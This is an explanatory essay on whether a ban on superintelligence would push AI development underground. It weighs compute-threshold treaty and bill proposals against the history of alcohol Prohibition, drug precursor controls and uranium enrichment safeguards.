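# Would a ban drive AI development underground? The comparisons with drug and alcohol prohibition and with uranium enrichment

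## What is the claim that a ban would drive AI underground, and who makes it?

Superintelligence is AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids its development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, issued a call for such a ban, which tens of thousands of people have signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes terms for a treaty. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the US Congress.

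Opponents of a ban on AI development commonly object that the work would continue in secret, as the liquor trade did in the United States under Prohibition in the 1920s and as the narcotics trade has under drug laws since. Advocates reply that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of making them, takes large installations full of scarce equipment. They argue that in this respect it resembles uranium enrichment, the process of raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium for reactor fuel or weapons, which governments have had some success in finding and controlling. Which comparison fits better depends largely on how people actually make AI.

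### How frontier AI is made

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called model weights. Scher and colleagues put their count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Software sets the weights during training. It runs the model on huge quantities of text and other data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

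This arithmetic is called compute. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and the totals for leading models exceed 10²⁴, a one with twenty-four zeros. The work is done on specialised chips in data centres. A common yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Planners add up chips of different makes by converting them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. One H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps half that in real training, so sixteen of them would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Performing ten times as many operations in three months would take around 2,500 H100s.

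Anyone with a copy of a trained model's weights can run it. Running it for a handful of users takes far fewer chips than training it did, and copying the weights takes none. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Afterwards, governments would have to police the system's use as well as its development, which would require more invasive controls.

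### What the proposals would forbid

The October 2025 statement is the least specific of the proposals. Its signatories ask for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The statement doesn't specify a threshold or an enforcer, so it is hard to say how people would evade the ban.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, supply both. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. Some developers had already passed the upper limit by 2025. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took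 about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By the arithmetic above, an owner who stayed within that cap could reach the lower threshold in about two weeks but would need years to reach the upper one.

The draft also restricts research. According to the historical estimate used for the draft, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a result that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and eventually a consumer's own computer would be enough, so a limit on chips alone would gradually stop working.

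The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is domestic criminal law. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines superintelligence as either a system that outdoes people at most cognitive tasks or one that can devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying either. It would also immediately halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the ceiling in the treaty draft. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from the department. The department would also have to pursue international agreements alongside the State Department, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).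 Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

One part of the bill applies well beyond the large laboratories. Del Schlangen, a critic who reviewed the text for the magazine Reason in November 2026, found that it bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The ban covers deployment inside a company, and it applies to reckless as well as intentional violations. Schlangen also points out that the sponsors, in their press release, credited present-day models with the ability to automate research and to hack into computers,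 which is another listed trait. If that is right, the bill would forbid some systems that companies already run.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that sponsors Sanders and Casar released three weeks before the bill, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The compute threshold and the charters fit that comparison because they affect a few large firms. The possession clause looks more like a drug law because it applies to everyone with a copy of the model file, not just to those who can assemble thousands of chips for training. If a developer has published a model's weights, a very large number of people could have copies. How much a ban invites evasion therefore depends partly on which clause is meant.

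### Two predictions, and who makes them

The claim that a ban would drive AI underground combines two predictions. One is that companies, criminal groups or governments would continue the work in secret, in breach of the ban. The other is that the work would move to permissive countries, meaning those that have not adopted the ban or do not enforce it, where developers would have no reason to hide. Both are forms of displacement, in which an activity that was supposed to end shifts to other producers, places or forms.

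Secret work has to be detected, while work in permissive countries shrinks as more of them sign on to the ban. But a new signatory might secretly continue a program it used to run openly, which would add to the work that has to be detected.

*The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a Mindplex essay by the futurist Giulio Prisco, makes both predictions forcefully. Adapting an old slogan, Prisco writes that "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". Prisco expects a Western ban to push research to less regulated places and China to accelerate its work. Prisco adds that North Korea or Iran might pursue superintelligence covertly, and that criminals and terrorists might build black-market versions from leaked code or in underground labs.

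A criminal gang lacks China's large AI industry, and Prisco does not estimate the chips, money or staff it would need. The essay also describes a Western ban, so its forecast about China does not apply to a treaty that China helps to lead. Prisco's precedent is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The laboratories ignored it, but a request that nobody enforced is weak evidence of what would happen under a law with prison terms.

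John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, made a narrower argument about the same letter in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*. He wrote in 2023 that the US government was clearly not going to start "prohibition-era-style raids" on companies suspected of unauthorised training. It lacked the people and the technical means to detect violations, so it would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and would almost never catch a violation without a whistleblower. Villasenor also rejected the nuclear comparison, because uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain, hard to work with and have very few other uses, while data and computing power are readily accessible and have endless lawful uses.

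This form of the objection is the easiest to test because it rests on claims about equipment. Part of it applies only to the moratorium under discussion, a short American one that would create no new agency. But the treaty draft would put inspectors inside data centres, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create a department. Villasenor's doubt that a government would be willing to carry out raids applies to those proposals too, however well designed they are.

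Another version of the drug comparison is about small groups scattered around the world, who take models with published weights and improve the software around them. A government would struggle to find these groups, though it can find a company with a vast fleet of chips about as easily as it can regulate a large pharmaceutical firm. Limits on compute would give everyone a stronger reason to get more out of each chip, much as drug enforcement, on one account, rewarded growers for producing more potent cannabis. Drug-policy writers call this the iron law of prohibition. This version is the hardest for advocates of a ban to answer because, under it, a ban would fail even if governments could control the large data centres.

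Other opponents make a similar but weaker claim, that a country with a ban would fall behind its rivals. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, summarises a 2025 op-ed in which the main harms of a ban are halted science and weakened security, with a warning that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. His 2026 ITIF statement on the Sanders–Casar bill likewise stresses the medical breakthroughs and lower costs that Americans would forgo. Villasenor, too, expected companies and governments abroad to continue investing. A country can fall behind because its rivals do what they were going to do anyway, whereas a ban displaces AI development only if it adds to the work elsewhere, by sending researchers, chips or money there. Casar has also faced a milder,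 related objection. Roll Call reported that some people inside and outside the tech industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause unless an international agreement comes with it.

Scher and colleagues give the most developed version of the advocates' reply. They argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. New chips can be traced from the factory because the supply chain is concentrated. For existing chips, they would rely on intelligence agencies, mandatory reporting, monitoring of power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research that the treaty would forbid.

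They acknowledge that their agreement could still fail, among other ways, through countries that stay outside it or covert state-backed projects in countries that join. They say it is hard to predict how well their measures would hold, and they accept that a halt has to cover every country to work. So the best-developed proposal for a ban and the best-known objection to it describe nearly the same dangers. The two sides disagree about how large a hidden or relocated project could grow and how soon others would notice it.

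### When a historical comparison carries over

In an argument from analogy, we expect a new case to have the same outcome as an earlier one because the two share some property. The inference is good only if that property helped cause the earlier outcome.

The slogan that bans drive things underground fails this test because the only shared property it identifies is the ban itself. Governments have banned both moonshine and undeclared enrichment plants, and if those bans had different results, the existence of a ban can't explain the difference. The advocates must meet the same test. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone will naturally compare it with the nuclear bomb. That danger doesn't make a hidden laboratory easier to find, although it may make governments more willing to enforce a rule.

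Five other properties could plausibly be the explanation: the number of producers, the smallest workable scale, the inputs, the visibility of the work, and who wants the product. Nobody can measure each one's effect separately, because there are few historical cases and the properties tend to occur together (things that people can make on a small scale usually have many makers). But it is still possible to describe how each would work.

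A state has to enforce a ban against every producer, and it can watch a dozen firms far more closely than a million cellars. The number of producers there could be under a ban depends on the smallest workable scale, meaning the least equipment someone needs to make a version worth having. If a kitchen is enough, closing the factories spreads production across many kitchens. For AI, this scale is the property most likely to change during a ban, because efficiency triples each year, so a comparison that holds one year might not hold five years later.

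If very few suppliers make an essential input, governments have a chokepoint, a stage of production where control of a few suppliers or sites gives control of the product. If the same input has many innocent uses, though, finding it proves little. Villasenor's Brookings article and the treaty draft are partly about different things. As Villasenor wrote, computing power in general is everywhere, but Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that few places have thousands of top-end AI chips. Even so, a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look from outside much like one that serves customers, so their draft has inspectors check what the chips are doing once somebody has located them.

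Visibility covers whatever could reveal an operation, such as its buildings, power supply, purchases and staff. Staff are easy to overlook, but a project that needs hundreds of specialists has hundreds of possible informants. Villasenor, who said violations would go undetected, made an exception for cases with a whistleblower.

Demand would also differ. Many people drink or use drugs, and each buys small amounts repeatedly, which can keep many small sellers in business. Superintelligence would attract different customers. President Trump said in September 2026, the week of the Chinese president's state visit to Washington, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Roll Call reported. If the keenest customer is a government, the party with the most reason to break the ban may also be responsible for enforcing it, and it has land, money and secrecy laws that bootleggers did not have.

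## What did banning alcohol and drugs do to their supply?

National Prohibition in the United States ran from January 1920 to December 1933. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, transporting, selling, importing or exporting intoxicating drinks. The Volstead Act, which enforced it, set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, ruling out even the moderate-strength beer that brewers had expected to keep selling. The act allowed sacramental wine and medicinal liquor, and people could keep liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests. Drinking itself stayed legal, and illegal suppliers had millions of potential customers.

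Prohibition closed almost the entire legal alcohol industry. The historian Jack Blocker, who judges Prohibition more kindly than most people do, gives the figures in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* The United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none in 1926. The number of distilleries fell by 85%, and most of those left made little except industrial alcohol. The number of wineries fell from 318 in 1914 to 27 in 1925. A few brewers survived by making other products, as Coors did with near beer, porcelain and malted milk, but most closed for good.

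So the big firms mostly quit rather than go underground, and other people took over the trade. *The Market for Illegal Goods*, by the economists Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), describes the newcomers as more willing to supply illegal bars and better at evading or bribing the police and the courts. They were presumably worse at making drink cheaply, or they would have dominated the business while it was legal. A ban on frontier AI might remove the leading companies just as thoroughly, and its success would then depend on whether anyone else could do their work.

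When the United States banned alcohol, many people could still make it or smuggle it in. Production passed from large plants to small domestic producers, which Blocker calls a reversal of the normal course of industrialisation. Grape growers prospered because the Volstead Act let them sell grape concentrate, which their customers could make into wine at home. Smugglers brought in more liquor over the border from Canada, and by sea from the Bahamas, then a British colony, and Saint-Pierre, a French island off Newfoundland. Several Canadian provinces had prohibition laws of their own, but Canadian distillers could still produce for export. American law did not reach merchants in these places, so they could sell openly and leave the smuggling to others.

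### How much people went on drinking

Bootleggers didn't report their sales, so there are no sales figures for the 1920s. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) instead uses statistics such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis and arrests for drunkenness. Heavy drinking contributes to all of these, so their levels during Prohibition give a rough idea of how much people were drinking.

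By this method, alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then climbed back to 60–70% over the next several years. It was almost the same just after Repeal as in the last years of Prohibition, and only later returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level.

None of these indicators measures drinking precisely. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, but a damaged liver can begin to heal soon after a person stops drinking, so deaths fall quickly when people drink less but rise slowly when they drink more. That lag could make a recovery in drinking look smaller than it was. Arrests depend on policing as well as drinking. National Prohibition also can't explain all of the fall, because deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness were already dropping steeply in the late 1910s, when many states had gone dry and the federal government had banned distilling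 liquor to save grain for the war.

Blocker gives more weight to the lasting reduction. After Repeal, when tax records resumed, Americans drank the equivalent of 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person a year, compared with 2.6 gallons per person of drinking age before Prohibition. This drop of more than half is larger than Miron and Zwiebel's figures imply for the same time. The starting point probably explains some of the difference, because 2.6 gallons was the highest level since the Civil War. The Great Depression had also left people with less money for drink by 1933, so Prohibition can't account for the whole decline.

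Miron later became more sceptical, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. This is compatible with low consumption in the early 1920s, because his conclusion is about how much of the change Prohibition caused. He offered three possible explanations: drinkers may have cared little about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or prices may not have risen much because black-market sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply.

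The evidence on how much Prohibition raised alcohol prices conflicts. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, reproduces figures in which beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by 270%, a difference that helped push the illegal trade toward stronger drink. Miron, however, thought the existing data gave some support to the idea that price rises were small. Even by Miron and Zwiebel's estimates, which show a large initial drop in consumption, illegal suppliers had replaced about half of the loss within several years.

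### How higher prices pay for new suppliers

Becker and colleagues explain why people keep entering an illegal trade while the police keep arresting those already in it. Their model depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. If they buy half a percent less, the elasticity is −0.5. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1.

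Suppose that dealers could sell a drug legally for $10 a unit, which just covers their costs, and that customers buy 100 units, spending $1,000 in total. The government then bans the drug. Each dealer now spends another $2 a unit on avoiding the police, loses one unit in four to seizure, and suffers a punishment equivalent to losing $12 for every unit seized. To sell three units, a dealer has to prepare four, which costs $48, and expects $12 in punishment. The total is $60, or $20 for each unit sold. Competition among dealers keeps the price close to this cost, so enforcement has doubled the price.

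If the elasticity is −0.5 at every price, doubling the price multiplies the quantity by 2 to the power of −0.5, or about 0.71. Customers buy about 71 units instead of 100, but they pay twice as much for each one, so their total spending rises 41%, to about $1,414.

The ban has cut consumption, as intended, but it has also raised the trade's revenue by $414. That money covers lost goods, bribes, hiding places and the risk of prison, so the average dealer is no better off. Dealers who escape arrest do earn more as punishments become harsher, because the price has to cover the losses of those who are caught. When the police arrest a dealer, someone else can take over at a price that already compensates for the danger.

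The result reverses when customers respond more strongly to price. At an elasticity of −1.5, doubling the price cuts purchases by about 65% and total spending by about 29%. The trade then has less money to replace the people and goods it loses. In Becker and colleagues' formula for small changes, the percentage change in spending equals (1 + elasticity) times the percentage change in the suppliers' costs. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% rise in costs raises spending by about 5%.

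Becker and colleagues say that no reliable estimates exist of how strongly drug users respond to price, because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce. The available studies centre on a price elasticity of about −0.5 but vary widely. Theory suggests that users of addictive goods respond more strongly over the long run, so the effect of a lasting price rise could grow. Becker and colleagues concluded that a tax on legal drugs could reduce use by more than the best-run ban. They calculated that, at an elasticity of −0.5, enforcement is worthwhile only if a drug's harm to society is more than twice its value to users.

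The example also assumes that every new dealer can supply the drug at the same cost as the last one. That is reasonable for something people can brew in a cellar or grow on another hillside. It is wrong if every dealer depends on an ingredient that governments can cut off, because dealers then can't supply more of the drug, however much customers will pay. The histories of coca and methaqualone show the difference.

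### Coca moved from one country to another

Cocaine comes from the leaf of the coca bush, which farmers grow mainly in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia. In the mid-1990s Peru had more than half of the world's coca fields and Colombia about a quarter. The Peruvian air force began shooting down planes carrying coca products to Colombia, which lowered the price Peruvian farmers could get, and Bolivia uprooted much of its crop. By 2000 Colombia had roughly three-quarters of the world's coca, while the total area planted had changed far less than how it was divided among the three countries.

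Colombia then sprayed and uprooted coca on a large scale with American support. Colombia's share of the crop shrank, planting in Peru grew again, and by the early 2010s the two countries were growing similar amounts. People who study drug policy call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

Coca leaf accounts for only a tiny part of the retail price of cocaine. Traffickers can therefore pay farmers in a new valley more than they would earn from other crops, while barely affecting the price in the United States. Farmers need land, labour and a buyer, and the Andes have plenty of land and labour. When a government clears coca from one district, it stops some farmers from growing it but does very little to reduce how much the region can grow.

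Coca growing in Colombia later expanded rather than just relocating. By 2022 the country's coca area and potential cocaine output were over three times their 2015 levels, according to economists quoted in LAist's *The record-breaking cocaine boom and its deadly fallout*. Prices fell as production rose, and the lower prices helped bring in new users. After decades of enforcement, there were still places to grow coca and people willing to grow it.

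Drug supply does sometimes shrink. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists a heroin shortage in Australia in 2000, another in western Europe in 2010, and falls in cocaine availability after American controls on chemicals in 1989 and 2006. All were temporary, and it is unclear why these disruptions reduced supply when other efforts did not. Lasting disappearances are much rarer, which is why one sleeping pill that did disappear has attracted so much attention.

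### Methaqualone largely disappeared from the United States

American doctors began prescribing the sedative methaqualone in 1965 under the brand name Quaalude. By 1972 it was among the country's most widely misused drugs. Some of the supply came from "stress clinics", which existed only to write prescriptions for it. But at the peak, about 85% of the misused tablets were counterfeits from abroad, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's official history (DEA, 2026).

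Gene Haislip, who led the agency's campaign, described it in an interview with Frontline, the American documentary series. American companies were then making about 7 tons of methaqualone a year, and officers had seized that much of the smuggled drug in three or four weeks. The smuggled tablets came from Colombia, but nobody there made the powder in them. Shipping papers seized at a Colombian port led Haislip to Hungary. Hungarian officials stopped all exports of the drug within three days of seeing the evidence and promised to recall a shipment that had already reached Switzerland.

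Haislip then traced other sources and repeated the approach. Frontline's *the quaalude lesson* names West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China as the countries whose factories supplied the powder. The DEA counts five source countries that tightened their export controls. According to United Nations figures that the DEA cites, only two countries still manufactured methaqualone by 1984. Congress ended the drug's medical use in the United States that year. By 1985 emergency rooms were recording 83% fewer cases involving methaqualone than in 1980.

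The agency has an obvious interest in claiming success, but independent evidence supports its main point. *Quaalude*, an essay on Points, a blog about the history of drugs and alcohol, cites a 2003–04 government survey in which only one in 25 people who had ever tried Quaalude was under 26, compared with one in six for cocaine. Twenty years after the factories stopped supplying the trade, very few young Americans had ever taken the drug.

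Foreign governments could close the factories without depriving many patients of the drug or ruining a large industry. In 1981 the DEA estimated that 80–90% of the world's output was going to the illegal trade, and doctors were already turning to other treatments for insomnia because of the drug's reputation. American authorities had also prosecuted stress clinics and steadily lowered the amount that domestic companies could make. These measures overlapped with the diplomacy, so the 83% fall does not show how much the factory closures achieved alone.

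The supply probably also stayed down because methaqualone was easy to replace. People who could no longer find Quaaludes could take other sedatives, which were common and cheap. The traffickers had other products too, and Haislip thought some were also shipping cocaine. Neither group had a strong reason to build a new supply of methaqualone from nothing. Because users could switch to other sedatives, a fall in emergency cases involving methaqualone does not prove that sedative misuse fell by as much.

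Methaqualone is still used in South Africa, where it is called Mandrax and ranks fourth in local surveys of drug use, behind cannabis, methamphetamine and heroin. According to Polity's *What will it take for South Africa to outsmart Mandrax traffickers* (2026), most of the supply comes from abroad, largely from India and China, and clandestine laboratories inside the country make some of the rest. In May 2026, South African border police found more than 700 kilograms of the drug in a single truck (Africanews, 2026).

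This weakens one explanation of the American success. *The quaalude lesson* says that only a few large manufacturers can make such sophisticated chemicals, but Polity describes the synthesis of methaqualone as relatively simple. If small laboratories can make it, closing the factories removed only the easy source, and too few people in the American market were willing to go to the trouble of replacing it. South Africa still has suppliers because demand for the drug has continued there.

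### Methamphetamine kept coming back

Judged by the number of factories alone, methamphetamine had as clear a chokepoint as methaqualone. Its makers relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold and allergy medicines. Both are precursors, meaning chemicals that become part of the drug. Just nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the Oregonian newspaper.

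Starting in 1989, an American law required wholesalers of listed chemicals to keep sales records that the police could examine. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews studies which found that methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 44% and one measure of hospital admissions by 35%. The law is more likely to have been responsible because arrests also fell for heroin and cocaine, which are made with chemicals it covered, but not for marijuana, which needs no such chemicals.

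However, the law exempted medicines containing ephedrine, a concession that Haislip made to their manufacturers and later called a mistake. Traffickers also found brokers abroad, who sent about 70 metric tons of ephedrine to Mexico. The DEA responded with the diplomacy that had worked against methaqualone. Over 18 months ending in 1995, it and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons on the way to drug cartels. Traffickers then relied mainly on the exempt medicines, and the industry, which had a large lawful market to protect, again opposed tighter rules.

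The best-measured episode came in mid-1995, when the US government shut down two companies that supplied precursor chemicals to methamphetamine makers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity dropped from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions fell by 35%, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%. The paper found no evidence of a substantial reduction in property crime or violence.

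The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests came close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. Action against two businesses had severely disrupted the market, and it is hard to imagine action against two moonshiners or two coca farmers doing the same. But demand remained, and so did other sources of the same chemicals, and the market reorganised.

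Governments later limited sales at the pharmacy counter. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared American states that introduced such limits at different times and estimated that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. It found no evidence that people used less of the drug.

The laboratories could close without a shortage partly because controls in the United States and Mexico had helped to replace many small producers with fewer, larger and more efficient ones in Mexico. Once both countries had controls, manufacturers in Mexico switched to other ingredients and outproduced their American competitors. According to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, their product made up most of the American supply by 2010, and the number of methamphetamine samples seized in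 the United States rose by 75% between 2014 and 2019.

Small local producers were making most of the Czech Republic's methamphetamine when the government restricted the chemicals used to make it. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports no clear reduction in arrests or non-fatal poisonings afterwards, but a growing role for organised crime and foreigners. A ban can evidently change who supplies a market without shrinking it, and the new suppliers may be harder to deal with.

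Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 such measures, most of them American and aimed at methamphetamine. Fourteen measures worked and 23 did not. The effects of the successful ones included a doubling of price, a 40% fall in purity and a 43% fall in the share of people who had used the drug in the past month. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years. Seven of the studies had a high risk that some other event had affected the results.

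Measures failed because they covered chemicals that producers were not using, because they concentrated on small operations, or because suppliers found other sources or routes. The tally of 14 successes in 37 is not a general success rate, since governments had often chosen the part of the supply chain where control was hardest. Twenty-five of the measures applied to retail sales, where sellers are numerous and quantities small, and only ten to wholesale trade.

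Those controls have not contained methamphetamine worldwide, whatever they achieved in particular places. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) reported that authorities in East and South-East Asia seized 349 tons of it in 2025, more than five times as much as a decade earlier. Seizures depend on police activity as well as production, but UNODC also concluded that the region's synthetic drug market was still expanding.

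### Why some supplies survived

Alcohol and coca had the most resilient supplies. Households could make wine from ordinary goods and farmers could grow coca on ordinary land, so removing a small group of producers would not end the trade. Closing every legal brewery in America reduced drinking for a time, but people could still make alcohol in almost every kitchen.

Comparing methaqualone with methamphetamine is more instructive, because both trades began with a handful of factories. The methaqualone factories had few lawful customers left, so governments could stop their exports with little harm to legal trade. Methamphetamine was made from ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which also went into medicines that millions of people bought. Each new control had to permit that legal trade, and traffickers got their chemicals from whatever sales were still allowed. When controls finally made the two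 chemicals scarce, large producers switched to others. Methaqualone traffickers could probably have found another source too, as the South African laboratories suggest, but their American customers could turn to other pills.

A small number of factories was therefore not enough to make a ban last. It gave governments a place to act, and in 1995 they disrupted a national market by closing two suppliers. Whether the effect lasted depended on what lawful uses the input had, whether a replacement was available, and whether customers would keep paying while suppliers looked for one. For a ban on AI, the lawful market for advanced chips and the possibility of doing without them therefore matter as much as the number of companies that make them.

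## How large and visible is uranium enrichment, and how well has it been controlled?

Like pseudoephedrine, enriched uranium has a large lawful market, because most nuclear power stations run on it. Governments therefore never tried to abolish enrichment the way they abolished methaqualone. They accepted that some countries would enrich uranium, tried to keep the equipment from others, and sent inspectors to check that plants licensed to make reactor fuel made nothing else.

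### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily enough to power most reactors or a bomb. Most reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so enrichment plants separate them using the difference in their masses, which is a little over 1%.

A conversion plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. In gaseous diffusion, compressors push this gas against a porous membrane. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster, so they pass through slightly more often. Each pass enriches the gas only a tiny amount, so operators have to repeat it in a series of stages called a cascade. Making reactor fuel this way takes some 1,400 stages, according to *Uranium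 Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, the lighter ones stay nearer the middle, and the machine draws off the gas in an enriched stream and a depleted one. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 20–50% higher in the enriched stream than in the depleted one, compared with at most 0.4% higher in a diffusion stage. Ten to twenty centrifuge stages are therefore enough to make reactor fuel. Each centrifuge handles very little gas, so a stage usually consists of many machines running in parallel.

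### What one bomb's worth of enrichment takes

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend on how much uranium a plant processes and how thoroughly it separates the isotopes. The formula gives each batch of uranium a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. The work done is the total value of the product and the waste, minus that of the natural uranium fed in.

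About 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% is commonly allowed for one bomb. If the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, making that amount takes about 5,460 kg of natural uranium and produces about 5,430 kg of waste. The values per kilogram used to calculate the enrichment work are 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the natural uranium, which gives a total of about 4,800 SWU. Leaving only 0.25% in the waste takes less natural uranium but about 5,200 SWU, so 5,000 SWU is a fair round number.

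By the same formula, about two-thirds of that work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5%, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 has already been removed. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than it would seem from the percentages. A typical large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU of enrichment a year, according to the World Nuclear Association, so a plant that could fuel one reactor could do the work for 28 bombs a year.

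The two methods differ most in their use of electricity. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU, so 5,000 SWU would take 12 million kWh, or a steady 1.4 megawatts for a year. Modern centrifuges use 40–50 kWh per SWU. At 50, the same work would take 250,000 kWh, which averages under 30 kilowatts over a year, roughly what two dozen American homes use. A newcomer's cruder machines would use more, but still far less than a diffusion plant.

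Even 1.4 megawatts would not stand out in an industrial country. Diffusion plants were conspicuous mainly because small ones were impractical. A plant with well over a thousand stages is huge however little uranium it produces, so governments built for large outputs to get the most for their money. The French plant at Tricastin, which made fuel for about ninety reactors, used most of the electricity from four reactors built beside it.

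Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes a comparison of enrichment plants by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

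The last commercial diffusion plant closed in 2013, so the image of enrichment as too big to hide comes from a technology the industry no longer uses. The commercial industry is still large and concentrated. In 2022, Russia's Rosatom, the European companies Urenco and Orano, and China's CNNC had almost all of the world's capacity of 61.5 million SWU a year. But enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes less than one ten-thousandth of that, so governments can watch every major supplier of reactor fuel and still miss a plant big enough to do it.

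### How the control system works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect their nuclear work. In exchange they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

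Many governments hold that this bargain allows any member to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. On that reading, according to an essay in a Century Foundation collection, North Korea did nothing wrong by building a plant that could process many bombs' worth of nuclear fuel, and its offence was to deny inspectors full access. Enrichment is thus a precedent for supervising a dangerous activity rather than forbidding it. An undeclared centrifuge plant is a violation, but when a plant has been declared, inspectors have to work out what its owners intend.

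Material accounting is the core of the system. Operators report how much uranium enters and leaves a plant and how enriched it is. Inspectors weigh and sample the uranium, compare the results with the operator's records, and use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits. They can't physically stop a diversion, but they are meant to detect it early enough for other governments to act, and the risk of getting caught is meant to deter attempts.

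Centrifuges cast doubt on that idea. A declared plant can switch from making reactor fuel to making weapons-grade uranium within days or weeks, which may be faster than diplomats can respond. Accounting also can't reveal an undeclared plant, because inspectors have no records of it to check.

Export controls are meant to make undeclared plants harder to build. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main supplier countries agreed on lists of equipment they would sell only under certain conditions. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control such exports and outlaw private trafficking.

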